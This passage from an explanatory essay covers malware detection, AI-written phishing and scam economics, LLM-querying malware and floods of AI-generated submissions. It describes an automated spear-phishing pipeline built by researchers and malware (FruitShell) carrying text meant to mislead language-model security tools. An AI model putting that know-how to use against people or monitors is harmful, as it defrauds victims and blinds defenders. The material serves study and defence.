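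A monitor can also wait for stronger evidence if it keeps copies of the files that a program changes. It might let a suspicious program rewrite 20 documents before stopping it and restoring the documents. A mistake then interrupts someone's work without destroying anything.

Ransomware writers have tried to make encryption harder to notice. Sophos' *LockFile ransomware's box of tricks* describes a program that encrypted documents in memory and left Windows to write them to disk, so monitoring the program's own disk activity revealed little. The program also left parts of each document unencrypted, so the result looked less random. Sophos, which sells antivirus software, reports that its monitor stopped LockFile on the first day without a signature. LockFile still had to make the documents unusable to earn a ransom, however it hid the encryption.

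Endpoint detection and response, or EDR, extends this monitoring across an organisation. Each computer or other device on the network, called an endpoint, runs a program that records events such as programs starting, files changing and connections opening, and sends them to a central service. An analyst who sees an alarm can trace the suspicious program back to the email that delivered it, look for the same sequence of events on other machines and cut an infected one off the network.

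Analysts have to read the alarms, and few of the events are real intrusions, so Axelsson's calculation applies here as well. EDR products deal with this by grouping related events into a single alarm, ranking alarms by severity and acting automatically only on the clearest ones. Organisations without enough analysts can pay the vendor to monitor the alarms.

### Allow-listing

An allow-list lets a computer run only programs that somebody has approved, instead of any program that hasn't been blocked, so creating a new variant doesn't help the attacker. This suits machines that do the same few jobs for years, such as cash machines and factory controllers. Apple applied a version of it to the iPhone, which by default runs only apps that Apple has approved.

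Allow-lists are harder to maintain on office computers, where people install software and updates change files. Administrators can instead approve everything from a given signer, which saves work but makes the list's security depend on the signer's key. In 2013 Bit9, which sold allow-listing software, disclosed that intruders had used one of its certificates to sign malware, so its customers' computers trusted the malware. The intruders had got in through machines on which Bit9 had not installed its own product.

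Allow-lists must also include the operating system's own tools, such as the programs administrators use to run scripts and control other machines. An intruder who uses those tools brings no new file for an allow-list, a signature or a reputation score to block.

### Intrusions without malware

Attackers have increasingly worked without malware. CrowdStrike, a large American EDR vendor, classed 82% of its detections in 2025 as malware-free, up from 51% in 2020, according to its *2026 Global Threat Report*. Intruders logged in with valid credentials and moved through systems that the organisation already trusted. Abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of incidents in cloud services.

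These figures are shares of detections among one company's customers, and one intrusion can produce several detections, so they do not show that 82% of intrusions involved no malware. A shift away from malware is still plausible, since spammers also turned to hijacked accounts when new ones became expensive. Behavioural detection is the remaining defence against such intruders, but it now has to distinguish a thief with a password from the employee who owns it, and both use the same programs.

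AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) reports a Polish laboratory's independent test of 12 antivirus products against 334 malware samples. The products blocked an average of 100%. About 84% of the blocking happened at the web layer, and 2% happened only once the malware was running. A product that missed none of the 334 samples could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) notes that attacks increasingly rely on legitimate Windows components, which can delay detection until the program has started. Every test case began with a malicious file, so the results are little evidence of how well the products would stop an intruder who logs in without using one.

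### The outage of July 2024

Antivirus and EDR programs need deep access to a computer to see what other programs do and to protect themselves from malware such as Storm, which tried to shut down antivirus programs as soon as it ran. CrowdStrike's program therefore ran partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers new rules for recognising the misuse of named pipes, channels through which programs exchange data. The rules required 21 pieces of information about each event, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by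 hand.

Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. They included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. No attacker was involved, but the insurance company Parametrix put the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

Antivirus updates had caused such damage before. In April 2010 a McAfee update wrongly flagged a Windows system file as malware and disabled many computers running Windows XP. The risk comes partly from how quickly vendors seem to need to respond to new variants. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of its program, but not the rule updates, which went to everyone at once.

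Sending the faulty July update to 1% of customers for an hour would probably have exposed the error. The other customers would have received the new rules an hour later, but this would have reduced their protection only slightly because the rules detected behaviour. A signature for a file that changes every 30 minutes is useless after an hour, but a behavioural rule stays useful for much longer because attackers cannot change their methods as easily as their files. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

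## AI-written phishing, scams and malware, 2022–2026

Intruders can often get an employee's password by asking for it. Phishing messages imitate a bank, a colleague or a familiar website to get the reader to enter a password, open a harmful file or send money. In spear phishing, the fraudster researches each recipient and writes to them individually. In business email compromise, the fraudster asks someone who can authorise payments, such as a finance director, to transfer money.

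Bulk email already cost almost nothing to send when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, in November 2022. A language model might still get more messages past filters (d in the profit formula) or persuade more readers (r). It could also lower the cost per message (c) of attacks that had taken up the attacker's time, such as spear phishing and scams that depend on a long correspondence.

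### How much malicious email AI writes

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, looked for AI-written text in hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email, so the researchers estimated how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by using emails from before ChatGPT's release, almost none of which can be AI-written. In a hypothetical example, if a detector flags 1% of the older emails and 50% of those from a recent month, about 49.5% of the recent emails are AI-written, or more if the detector also misses some.

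The researchers checked three detectors in this way and took their estimates from the most precise one. They concluded that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise. The method assumes that people still write spam as they did in 2022. If human spammers have since adopted a more formal style, the detector will count some of their emails as AI-written.

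According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI-written emails were more formal and grammatical than the others but no more urgent. Some looked like rewordings of a single message, which suggests attackers were testing which version worked best. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

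Barracuda thinks that better writing probably helps malicious emails get past filters, but this study could not test that because it covered only emails that Barracuda had caught. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) covers phishing that did get through. Baker and Cartier work for Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise and report phishing. Its analysts examined samples of the messages that employees reported. Until November 2025, under 5% of these showed signs of AI. The share rose to 56% in December and was 40% in January 2026.

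The analysts looked for traces such as tidy labels in the message's hidden code, emojis beside the buttons and boxes with a thick left border. These traces come from a message's template. Many fraudsters buy their templates, so one popular seller who started using AI could account for much of the jump. Baker and Cartier described the messages as polished versions of familiar ones, sent in bulk.

In early 2025, AI-written mail made up half of the spam that Barracuda caught but under 5% of the phishing that Hoxhunt's users reported. The gap could mean that AI-written mail passed filters less often than other mail, but it is weak evidence either way because the two studies counted different kinds of mail and looked for different signs of AI. Another training company, KnowBe4, put the AI-driven share of phishing at 86%, according to Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are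 Now AI-Driven*. The estimates depend on what each company counts as AI.

Security companies also point to the number of variants as a sign of AI. TechNadu's *AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025* reports that the company Cofense found that 76% of phishing attacks began with a unique link and 82% of malicious files were unique. Both figures can be explained without AI, since nearly all the malware files that Microsoft blocked in 2017 were already unique. Cofense also found that attackers were reusing hidden infrastructure behind the new links, according to The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204%*, so defenders could still recognise what the links led to.

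### What people clicked on

The first controlled experiments on AI-written phishing were small. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues describe a test by Heiding and colleagues with 112 participants. Emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, achieved click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%. A year later, Heiding's group reported that AI emails matched those by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 participants, each of whom received one kind. Arbitrary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, emails by human experts 54%, fully automated emails 54%, and automated emails with some human help 56%.

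With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that personalised emails beat arbitrary ones, but it provides very little evidence about whether the software matched the experts.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran their test on all 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. The researchers' software worked as follows:

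1. It searched the web for each employee's email address and kept the first five pages. It found information about 4,010 people.
2. A language model picked out the passages about that person, and another condensed them into a short profile.
3. A third model chose a suitable sender from a prepared list, such as a conference organiser, and wrote an email to fit the profile.

A senior security researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received either a generic fake password reset written by people or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o. To allow a fair comparison, the researchers also sent the generic emails to about 600 people who had public information available.

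| Email | Clicked, among people with public information | Clicked, among people without |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% | |
| Personalised by language models | 10.4% | |
| Generic, by a language model | about 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Generic, by people | about 4.9% | 4.0% |

The researchers concluded that personalisation by language models almost tripled the click rate. That comparison includes people with no public information about them, who received most of the generic emails and clicked on them less often than the others did. Among people with public information, the click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times the rate for generic ones.

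Fluent writing alone made little difference. Across all recipients, the model's generic email got slightly fewer clicks than the one people had written. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using emails generated from people's social media posts. Language models rated 75% to 92% of these emails as personalised, compared with 8.6% of a sample of real phishing emails. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the social media material, not the models' fluency. However, the study did not test whether people would click.

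More information about the target did not always help either. Czybik and colleagues found that people with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, about half as often as the rest. The model repeated the few facts in a short profile, but it paraphrased long profiles and wrote messages that were less closely tied to the person.

The researcher's handwritten emails did more than twice as well as the automated ones, but only 99 were delivered, so their true success rate is uncertain, roughly 17% to 34%. Czybik and colleagues regard 10% as a lower bound because they used small models on their own computers and every employee had been told to expect a phishing test. Today's best models are far more capable, and the gap may have closed. In September 2026 KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported Brigham Young University research in which people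 were more likely to fall for AI-written scams than human-written ones.

Clicking a phishing link does not by itself mean that anything has been stolen. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that recommends counting how many people give away their passwords and how many report the message, as well as how many click.

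### What a personalised email is worth

The automated emails cost just under 3 cents each, including web searches and computer rental. The researcher took seven minutes per email, which costs $3.50 at $30 an hour. Each click cost about 29 cents for the automated emails and $14 for the researcher's, so automation was about 50 times cheaper per click even though its emails were less convincing. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the later version of the Heiding group's study, also estimates that automation raises the profit from large campaigns by up to 50 times.

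At 3 cents, however, each email costs 375 times what spammers charged for bulk email in 2008. In return the attacker gets about 4.5 more clicks per hundred emails, at about 66 cents for each additional click. That is a trivial sum for someone trying to divert a company's payment. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from APWG, an industry group that collects phishing reports, puts the average amount sought in wire-transfer fraud by email at $61,732. AI thus made personalized email cheap enough for fraud against employees, but it would still have been too expensive for Storm's pharmacy, which took in about 26 cents per visitor.

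This calculation assumes that generic and personalised emails reach readers equally often. Filters stop nearly all bulk phishing, but the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of the experiment's 3,949 emails. A few thousand emails from new senders would have given a reputation system little data to judge them by. Czybik and colleagues note that the filter could have caught their emails by the reused sender names once someone had noticed the pattern.

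Language models can also help defenders. The Heiding group had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. But even if all 381 had been legitimate, finding no false positives would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.8%, many times what Gmail tolerates.

Criminals seem to have been slower than researchers to automate personalisation. Baker and Cartier found that automatic personalisation was common in real phishing but often poor, with leftover placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" in place of the recipient's company. They saw no decline in such mistakes during 2025. APWG counted an 88% rise in attempts at wire-transfer fraud in the second quarter of 2026, but its figures don't separate AI's contribution from other causes.

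Czybik and colleagues expect the threat to grow and doubt that filters will contain it. They recommend limiting the damage one mistaken click can do, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* agrees that AI has made phishing more effective and more widespread, but says the defences remain largely the same. The two views are compatible, since a second proof of identity works equally well however convincing the email is.

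### Why scammers said they were from Nigeria

Many scams need more from the victim than a click. In the "Nigerian" scam, an email offers the reader a share of a hidden fortune, and the scammer then spends days or weeks persuading anyone who replies to pay fees in advance. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of such emails in an online collection mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. By then the country's name was so closely associated with the fraud that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria". A scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would have named another country.

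Herley argued that scammers use absurd stories because replies take time to handle. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence, and most people who reply become suspicious before they pay. An absurd story drives away these false positives at the start, and those who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

An example with invented figures illustrates the effect. A scammer can send a million people either an absurd story or a plausible one. Each victim yields a net $1,000, and each failed correspondence costs $50 in labour, or 50 cents if a language model conducts it.

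| | Absurd story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Victims who pay | 10 | 25 |
| Profit with human labour | $5,500 | −$73,750 |
| Profit with a language model | $9,955 | $24,013 |

A plausible story finds a scammer more victims, but it loses a great deal of money if the scammer relies on human labour. It becomes the better choice if the scammer uses a language model. The plausible story raises the number of victims from 10 to 25 and draws 20 times as many people into conversation.

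Herley put the argument in a general form:

profit = N × (v × T × G − (1 − v) × F × K)

Here N is the number of people, v the share who would pay if the scammer pursued them, G the gain from each victim and K the cost of a wasted attempt. T is the fraction of those who would pay whom the scammer pursues, and F is the same fraction for everyone else. The scammer can rank people, imperfectly, by how likely they seem to pay. In Herley's main example, someone who would pay ranks above someone who would not 90% of the time. The scammer profits most by working down the ranking until the next wasted attempts cost more than the next victims bring in.

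Suppose the gain from a successful scam is nine times the cost of a wasted attempt. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the scammer does best by pursuing 82% of the potential victims and 18% of everyone else. If only one in 100 is, the best choice falls to 34% and 1.3%, because there are far more people on whom an attempt would be wasted. The scammer then leaves about two-thirds of the potential victims alone because they are too hard to pick out. If a language model cuts the cost of a wasted attempt by a factor of 100, the best choice rises to 98% and 62%. The scammer finds nearly three times as many victims but approaches 38 times as many people.

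Cheap conversation would also weaken some other protections that Herley described. If the same potential victims were spread over 20 scams, each needing its own approach, the scammer would find only about 2% of them instead of 34%. If each conversation cost a hundredth as much, the scammer would find about 68% of them. Scammers need many examples of victims to learn whom to pursue. These are hard to get when victims are rare, but cheap conversations would supply them. Herley also suggested wasting scammers' time with plausible replies that lead nowhere. In the invented example, each reply would cost the scammer 50 cents instead of $50.

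Somebody would still have to move the stolen money, but only after a scam succeeded, so this work would reduce the gain from each victim without making plausible stories less attractive.

### Persuasion by machine

Herley's argument matters for AI only if a model can hold the conversation about as well as a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

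Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters trained with the same AI for eight hours, it still led them by 4.1 points. By the researchers' main estimate, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average.

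AI's advantage came from how fast it could supply information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the trained debaters.

In the last experiment, 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and an AI system each tried to persuade people to donate real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation, the typical length in the first experiment, would have cost about £33.

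Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such systems could remove the shortage of human workers that has limited scams. The donation experiment is the closest evidence, since a scam also asks for money. But the participants had agreed to take part and were giving to a well-known charity. A scammer has to get a stranger to start talking and then to pay an unfamiliar recipient, and the experiment did not measure how AI affects either step.

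Few studies have measured real scams. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam text messages that people had posted on Reddit, found that scams asking for a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became available in that period, but cheap phishing kits also became more common. The researchers could not tell which messages an AI model had written, and they cite earlier work showing that scam operations still rely on human labour.

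The most damaging intrusions also still relied on human callers. Baker and Cartier describe an alliance of criminal groups, formed in 2025, that targeted airlines and retailers, among others. Its members used imitation voices and video but needed people to make the calls that gained them access. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers who studied Barracuda's emails, was not concerned about AI-written spam as long as it remained text. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that he worried about cheap voice cloning, which could make impersonation much more effective.

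### Malware that asks a model for code

In November 2025 Google reported that criminals and state hackers had gone beyond using AI to save work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", with malware that consulted a language model while it ran. The programs it covered were at very different stages:

- **PromptSteal** was in real use. Russian military hackers deployed it against Ukrainian organisations, and the Ukrainian government discovered it in July 2025, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* explains that it asked a freely available Chinese model, over the internet, to write one-line Windows commands. It then ran them to collect and steal data.
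- **QuietVault**, also in use, stole software developers' credentials. It used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.
- **FruitShell** gave intruders remote control of a computer. It contained text meant to mislead security products that use language models.
- **PromptFlux** was an experiment. CircleID describes how it asked Google's model Gemini to rewrite its source code every hour.

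PromptFlux is the closest of these to the old polymorphic viruses. Its design is server-side polymorphism with a language model generating the new versions, but at one version an hour it would have changed half as often as the Storm worm did in 2007. A language model could also rewrite the whole program, as metamorphic viruses did, but like them it can introduce errors.

Malware that queries a model also leaves new evidence. It must contain the service's address and instructions for the model, and a scanner can search for both. It must also send requests over the network. These would stand out on a factory controller, but software developers' computers send such requests all day, so an alarm there would produce many false positives. PromptSteal's commands did not exist until the model wrote them, so a scanner could not find them in the file. They still had to run on the victim's computer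 to collect anything, and behavioural detection looks for that kind of activity.

Google's researchers called the technique "still nascent", though a significant step towards malware that adapts by itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*. In *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that hackers had used PromptSteal in live operations, while PromptFlux only attempted to modify itself. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) again emphasised time saved, reporting that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

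Cheaper programming may matter more than programs that rewrite themselves. A model that writes working code lowers the cost of programming, which was probably Storm's main expense, and would let smaller groups attempt what once took a skilled team. The finished program may contain no sign of AI, so counts of malware that calls a model would not include it.

Attackers whose malware calls a model while it runs depend on whoever operates that model. Google can refuse PromptFlux's requests to Gemini or close the account behind them. Billy Leonard of Google's threat group told Axios that the team was closely watching PromptSteal's use of an open model. Anyone can download such a model and run a private copy that no AI company can switch off. Malware that uses a private copy has to contact the attacker's own server, though, and defenders can block the server's address or have it disconnected, as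 they did with the machines that controlled Srizbi.

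## Floods of AI-written submissions and automated visits, 2023–2026

A company can block the server behind malware without losing anything it wants, but a magazine, free software project or government agency that invites public contributions has to keep accepting messages from strangers. A flood can seriously harm an intake channel, meaning any place where an institution takes submissions from people it does not know, even if staff eventually reject every worthless item.

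### The cost of reading

Software handles nearly all spam, and a person can delete the rest in a second. An editor or programmer usually has to read a submission to judge its worth, and often knows nothing about the sender. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that manufacturers build into phones, cars and televisions. He writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that most people who report security flaws to curl have never contacted the project before, and that many use pseudonyms. A reputation system would rate nearly all of them as untrustworthy, including those who had found a real flaw.

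A plausible report can also take longer to refute than to write. Curl received nine reports in one week of December 2025, and one was genuine. Stenberg wrote in the newsletter *Daniel's week* (27 December 2025) that the longest was 736 lines and that some took substantial time to disprove.

If a sender with a language model produces a report in one minute, a volunteer needs an hour to check it, and 5% of reports are valid, volunteers spend 20 hours checking reports for each valid one they find. One sender could fill a volunteer's 40-hour week in 40 minutes. An hour per report may be too low. In his July 2025 post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that a report typically occupied three or four people, each for half an hour and sometimes for as long as three hours. About 5% of that year's reports had been valid.

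Many projects pay a bounty, a reward for each valid report. If the bounty is $500, the sender in the example, whose reports are valid 5% of the time, earns $25 on average for a minute's work. If only one report in 1,000 is valid, the sender still earns $30 an hour, while the project spends 1,000 hours of review on each flaw it learns about. The project could require a deposit and keep it when a report proves worthless. A deposit of just over 50 cents would make sending unprofitable if one report in 1,000 were valid. If 5% were valid, the deposit would have to be more than $26, and an honest beginner who is right one time in 20 would lose money too.

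### Fake comments to a regulator, 2017

People could flood an intake channel before capable language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received about 22 million, and the New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that spent $4.2 million on about 8.5 million comments, which its contractors had signed with the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had sent 7.7 million using a program that invented the names.

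The contractors' comments cost about 49 cents each because the campaign wanted real names; the text itself was almost free. The data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments generated from a single template with interchangeable phrases, much as Storm's operators generated spam. He could group them because the same phrases kept recurring.

The FCC repealed the rule that December and said it weighed the legal substance of comments, not their number. The fake comments may therefore not have changed the decision, but they made the public response almost useless as a measure of opinion. Three of the contractors later paid $4.4 million in penalties.

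Language models can write many submissions without recurring phrases. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance, and sent them to the federal government's website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received on the proposal. When Weiss asked people to pick out the machine-written comments, they did no better than chance.

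### Security reports to curl

Curl had paid bounties since 2019. In May 2025 Stenberg said the project had still not seen a valid report made with AI help and was "effectively being DDoSed" (Willison, 2025), meaning that reports were overwhelming it like a flood of internet traffic. Curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Curl also banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and shamed them in public, which helped but not enough. According to *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025, curl received 12 reports in one week through HackerOne, the website that handled its bounty, and confirmed none.

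Curl stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026. It also moved its intake from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the bounty.

The invented reports almost disappeared, but the total number of reports doubled. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send worthless reports, but the models were improving at the same time. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which suggests that better models explain much of the change.

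Better reports made more work for maintainers, because a genuine flaw needs a fix, an investigation of when it first appeared and a published warning, whereas they can close an invented report once somebody has disproved it. *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026 records 18 reports in 24 hours. Two years earlier, curl had taken two months to receive that many. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost every day on the reports and working longer than his usual 50 hours a week.

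The project then closed the channel completely from 1 July to 3 August, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Only one report arrived by email, and he ignored it. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that no emergency occurred, paying customers noticed no difference and the maintainers recovered their enthusiasm. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage during the closure. The break did not reduce the supply of flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 fixes for the October release.

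Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This also lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the repaired version. Curl still keeps serious reports private.

AI also found real faults in curl. In the autumn of 2025, while worthless reports were arriving through the public form, the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle produced a list of 809 potential problems. *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025 reports that about 15% of them, roughly 120, led to fixes. The people running the tools worked with the project and remained available afterwards. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic using the company's scanning service reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which could in rare conditions let a hostile server run its own code on a user's machine.

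In November the same service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and four reports that described no fault, so the model was much better at finding mistakes than at judging how serious they were.

Models now also supply a reproducer, a small program that triggers the reported fault. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report. Maintainers can run it to check the claim without relying on the report's prose, much as an antivirus emulator runs a suspect program instead of relying on how its code is written. A person still has to decide whether the fault could harm anybody.

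### Manuscripts

Editors have no automatic test for whether a short story works. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that pays 12 cents a word, normally received about 1,100 stories a month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, its editor Neil Clarke found that 38% of submissions were leading to bans for plagiarism or machine writing. By noon on 20 February, the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023), and Clarke closed submissions.

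Clarke (2023) noted in *A Concerning Trend* that the flood was much worse at magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions. Websites promoting quick ways to earn money by writing were directing people to these magazines.

Clarkesworld reopened in March with a program that Clarke wrote to check submissions and move suspicious ones to a separate queue. He reads that queue himself, so the other readers can work at their normal pace. He keeps the criteria secret and changes them regularly. Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024) reports that about half of the 1,500 to 2,500 stories arriving each month in 2024 were machine-written. The magazine has stayed open through surges much worse than the one that closed it.

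Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024, and the number of suspicious stories grew by about the same amount. Many of the suspicious stories appeared to be partly written or translated by AI, which is harder to detect than a story written entirely by a model, so Clarke's count may miss some.

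Researchers use the website arXiv to share papers before other experts review them. On 31 October 2025, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Review articles survey earlier work and position papers argue for an opinion, so neither needs new results. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write".

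The rule covered a small part of the site, and total submissions kept growing. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports that they passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March 2026, twice the number in 2020. The rule also left journals and conferences to read the papers, and they had floods of their own. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *More Versus Better* that submissions to the management journal Organization Science rose 42% between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. Papers with AI-written abstracts accounted for nearly all of the increase. Editors rejected almost all of the papers that relied heavily on AI writing, many without sending them to reviewers, but someone still had to look at each one.

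By July 2026 arXiv was also suspending authors for a year if their papers contained obvious traces of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Moderators can verify these traces quickly and will seldom punish an innocent author, but a careful cheat can remove them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that new detection tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI improves and users adapt to the site's measures.

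### Music uploads

The French streaming service Deezer can accept far more low-quality submissions than a magazine can because its staff don't have to listen to each track. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 10,000 in January 2025. On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. Deezer's software detects and labels these tracks, the service leaves them out of its recommendations, and listeners can now hide them.

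These tracks attract only 1% to 3% of listening, and up to 85% of that listening was fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload music and run programs that play it so they can collect a share of the royalties. Deezer withholds payment for the plays it recognises as fraudulent, which targets fraudsters' income, as closing spammers' merchant accounts did. With AI, fraudsters can generate many tracks and spread the plays across them. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, had collected over $10 million by spreading plays across hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs so that no single song would have a suspicious number.

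Automatic labelling can still hurt human musicians. If each day Deezer's detector wrongly flagged a hypothetical 0.1% of 80,000 human-made tracks, Deezer would drop 80 of them from its recommendations.

### Crawlers and the Anubis gate

Websites also receive visits from crawlers, programs that copy pages without submitting anything. AI companies use them to collect training material and to answer users' questions. Small sites began to have trouble when crawlers requested every version of every file. The crawlers often spread these requests across thousands of home internet addresses, with only a few from each, so limits on requests per address did little to stop them.

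In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, which stands between a website and its visitors:

1. The visitor's browser asks for a page, and Anubis sends back a small program and a random challenge.
2. The program solves the challenge by trial and error, as in hashcash. At the original default of 16 binary zeros, this takes 65,536 attempts on average, a sixteenth of the work in a default stamp.
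3. Anubis checks the answer and gives the browser a cookie, a small file that lets it visit the site for a week without another puzzle.

A crawler that solves one Anubis puzzle and keeps the cookie can copy thousands of pages, so the work per page is trivial. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated that about 11,500 sites used Anubis. A small cloud server that Google offers for free could make about two million attempts a second, so it would need only six minutes to get a week's access to all of them. Proof-of-work schemes like this have the same weakness that Clayton and Laurie found in email stamps, since a puzzle easy enough for honest users to tolerate is too easy to hinder an operator with many machines.

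Anubis nevertheless stopped many crawlers, because simple ones download text without running the programs that a page contains. To get past it, operators had to change their crawlers' software, and some have. Codeberg, a German non-profit host of free software, reported in August 2025 that AI crawlers could now solve the puzzles. Iaso had described the puzzle as a placeholder until the project developed better ways to recognise automated browsers. Anubis also shuts out honest visitors who have disabled such programs in their browsers, and people with old phones wait longest.

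Website owners can also charge crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing a system that lets an owner set a price per page. The system blocks crawlers that have not agreed to pay and tells them the price, and Cloudflare collects the money from those that do pay. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, copying a million pages would cost $1,000. The system can charge only crawlers that identify themselves, so owners must still detect those that pose as ordinary browsers.

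### Who could still get in

Cloudflare's customers charge companies, but most intake channels would have to charge individuals. When Clarke announced on Twitter that Clarkesworld was closing to submissions, he wrote that charging a fee "sacrifices too many" legitimate authors. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for security reports but rejected it as hostile for an open project. The project also had no way to handle the money. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged $100 per paper but exempted papers whose authors had no other submission to the conference, which spared most newcomers.

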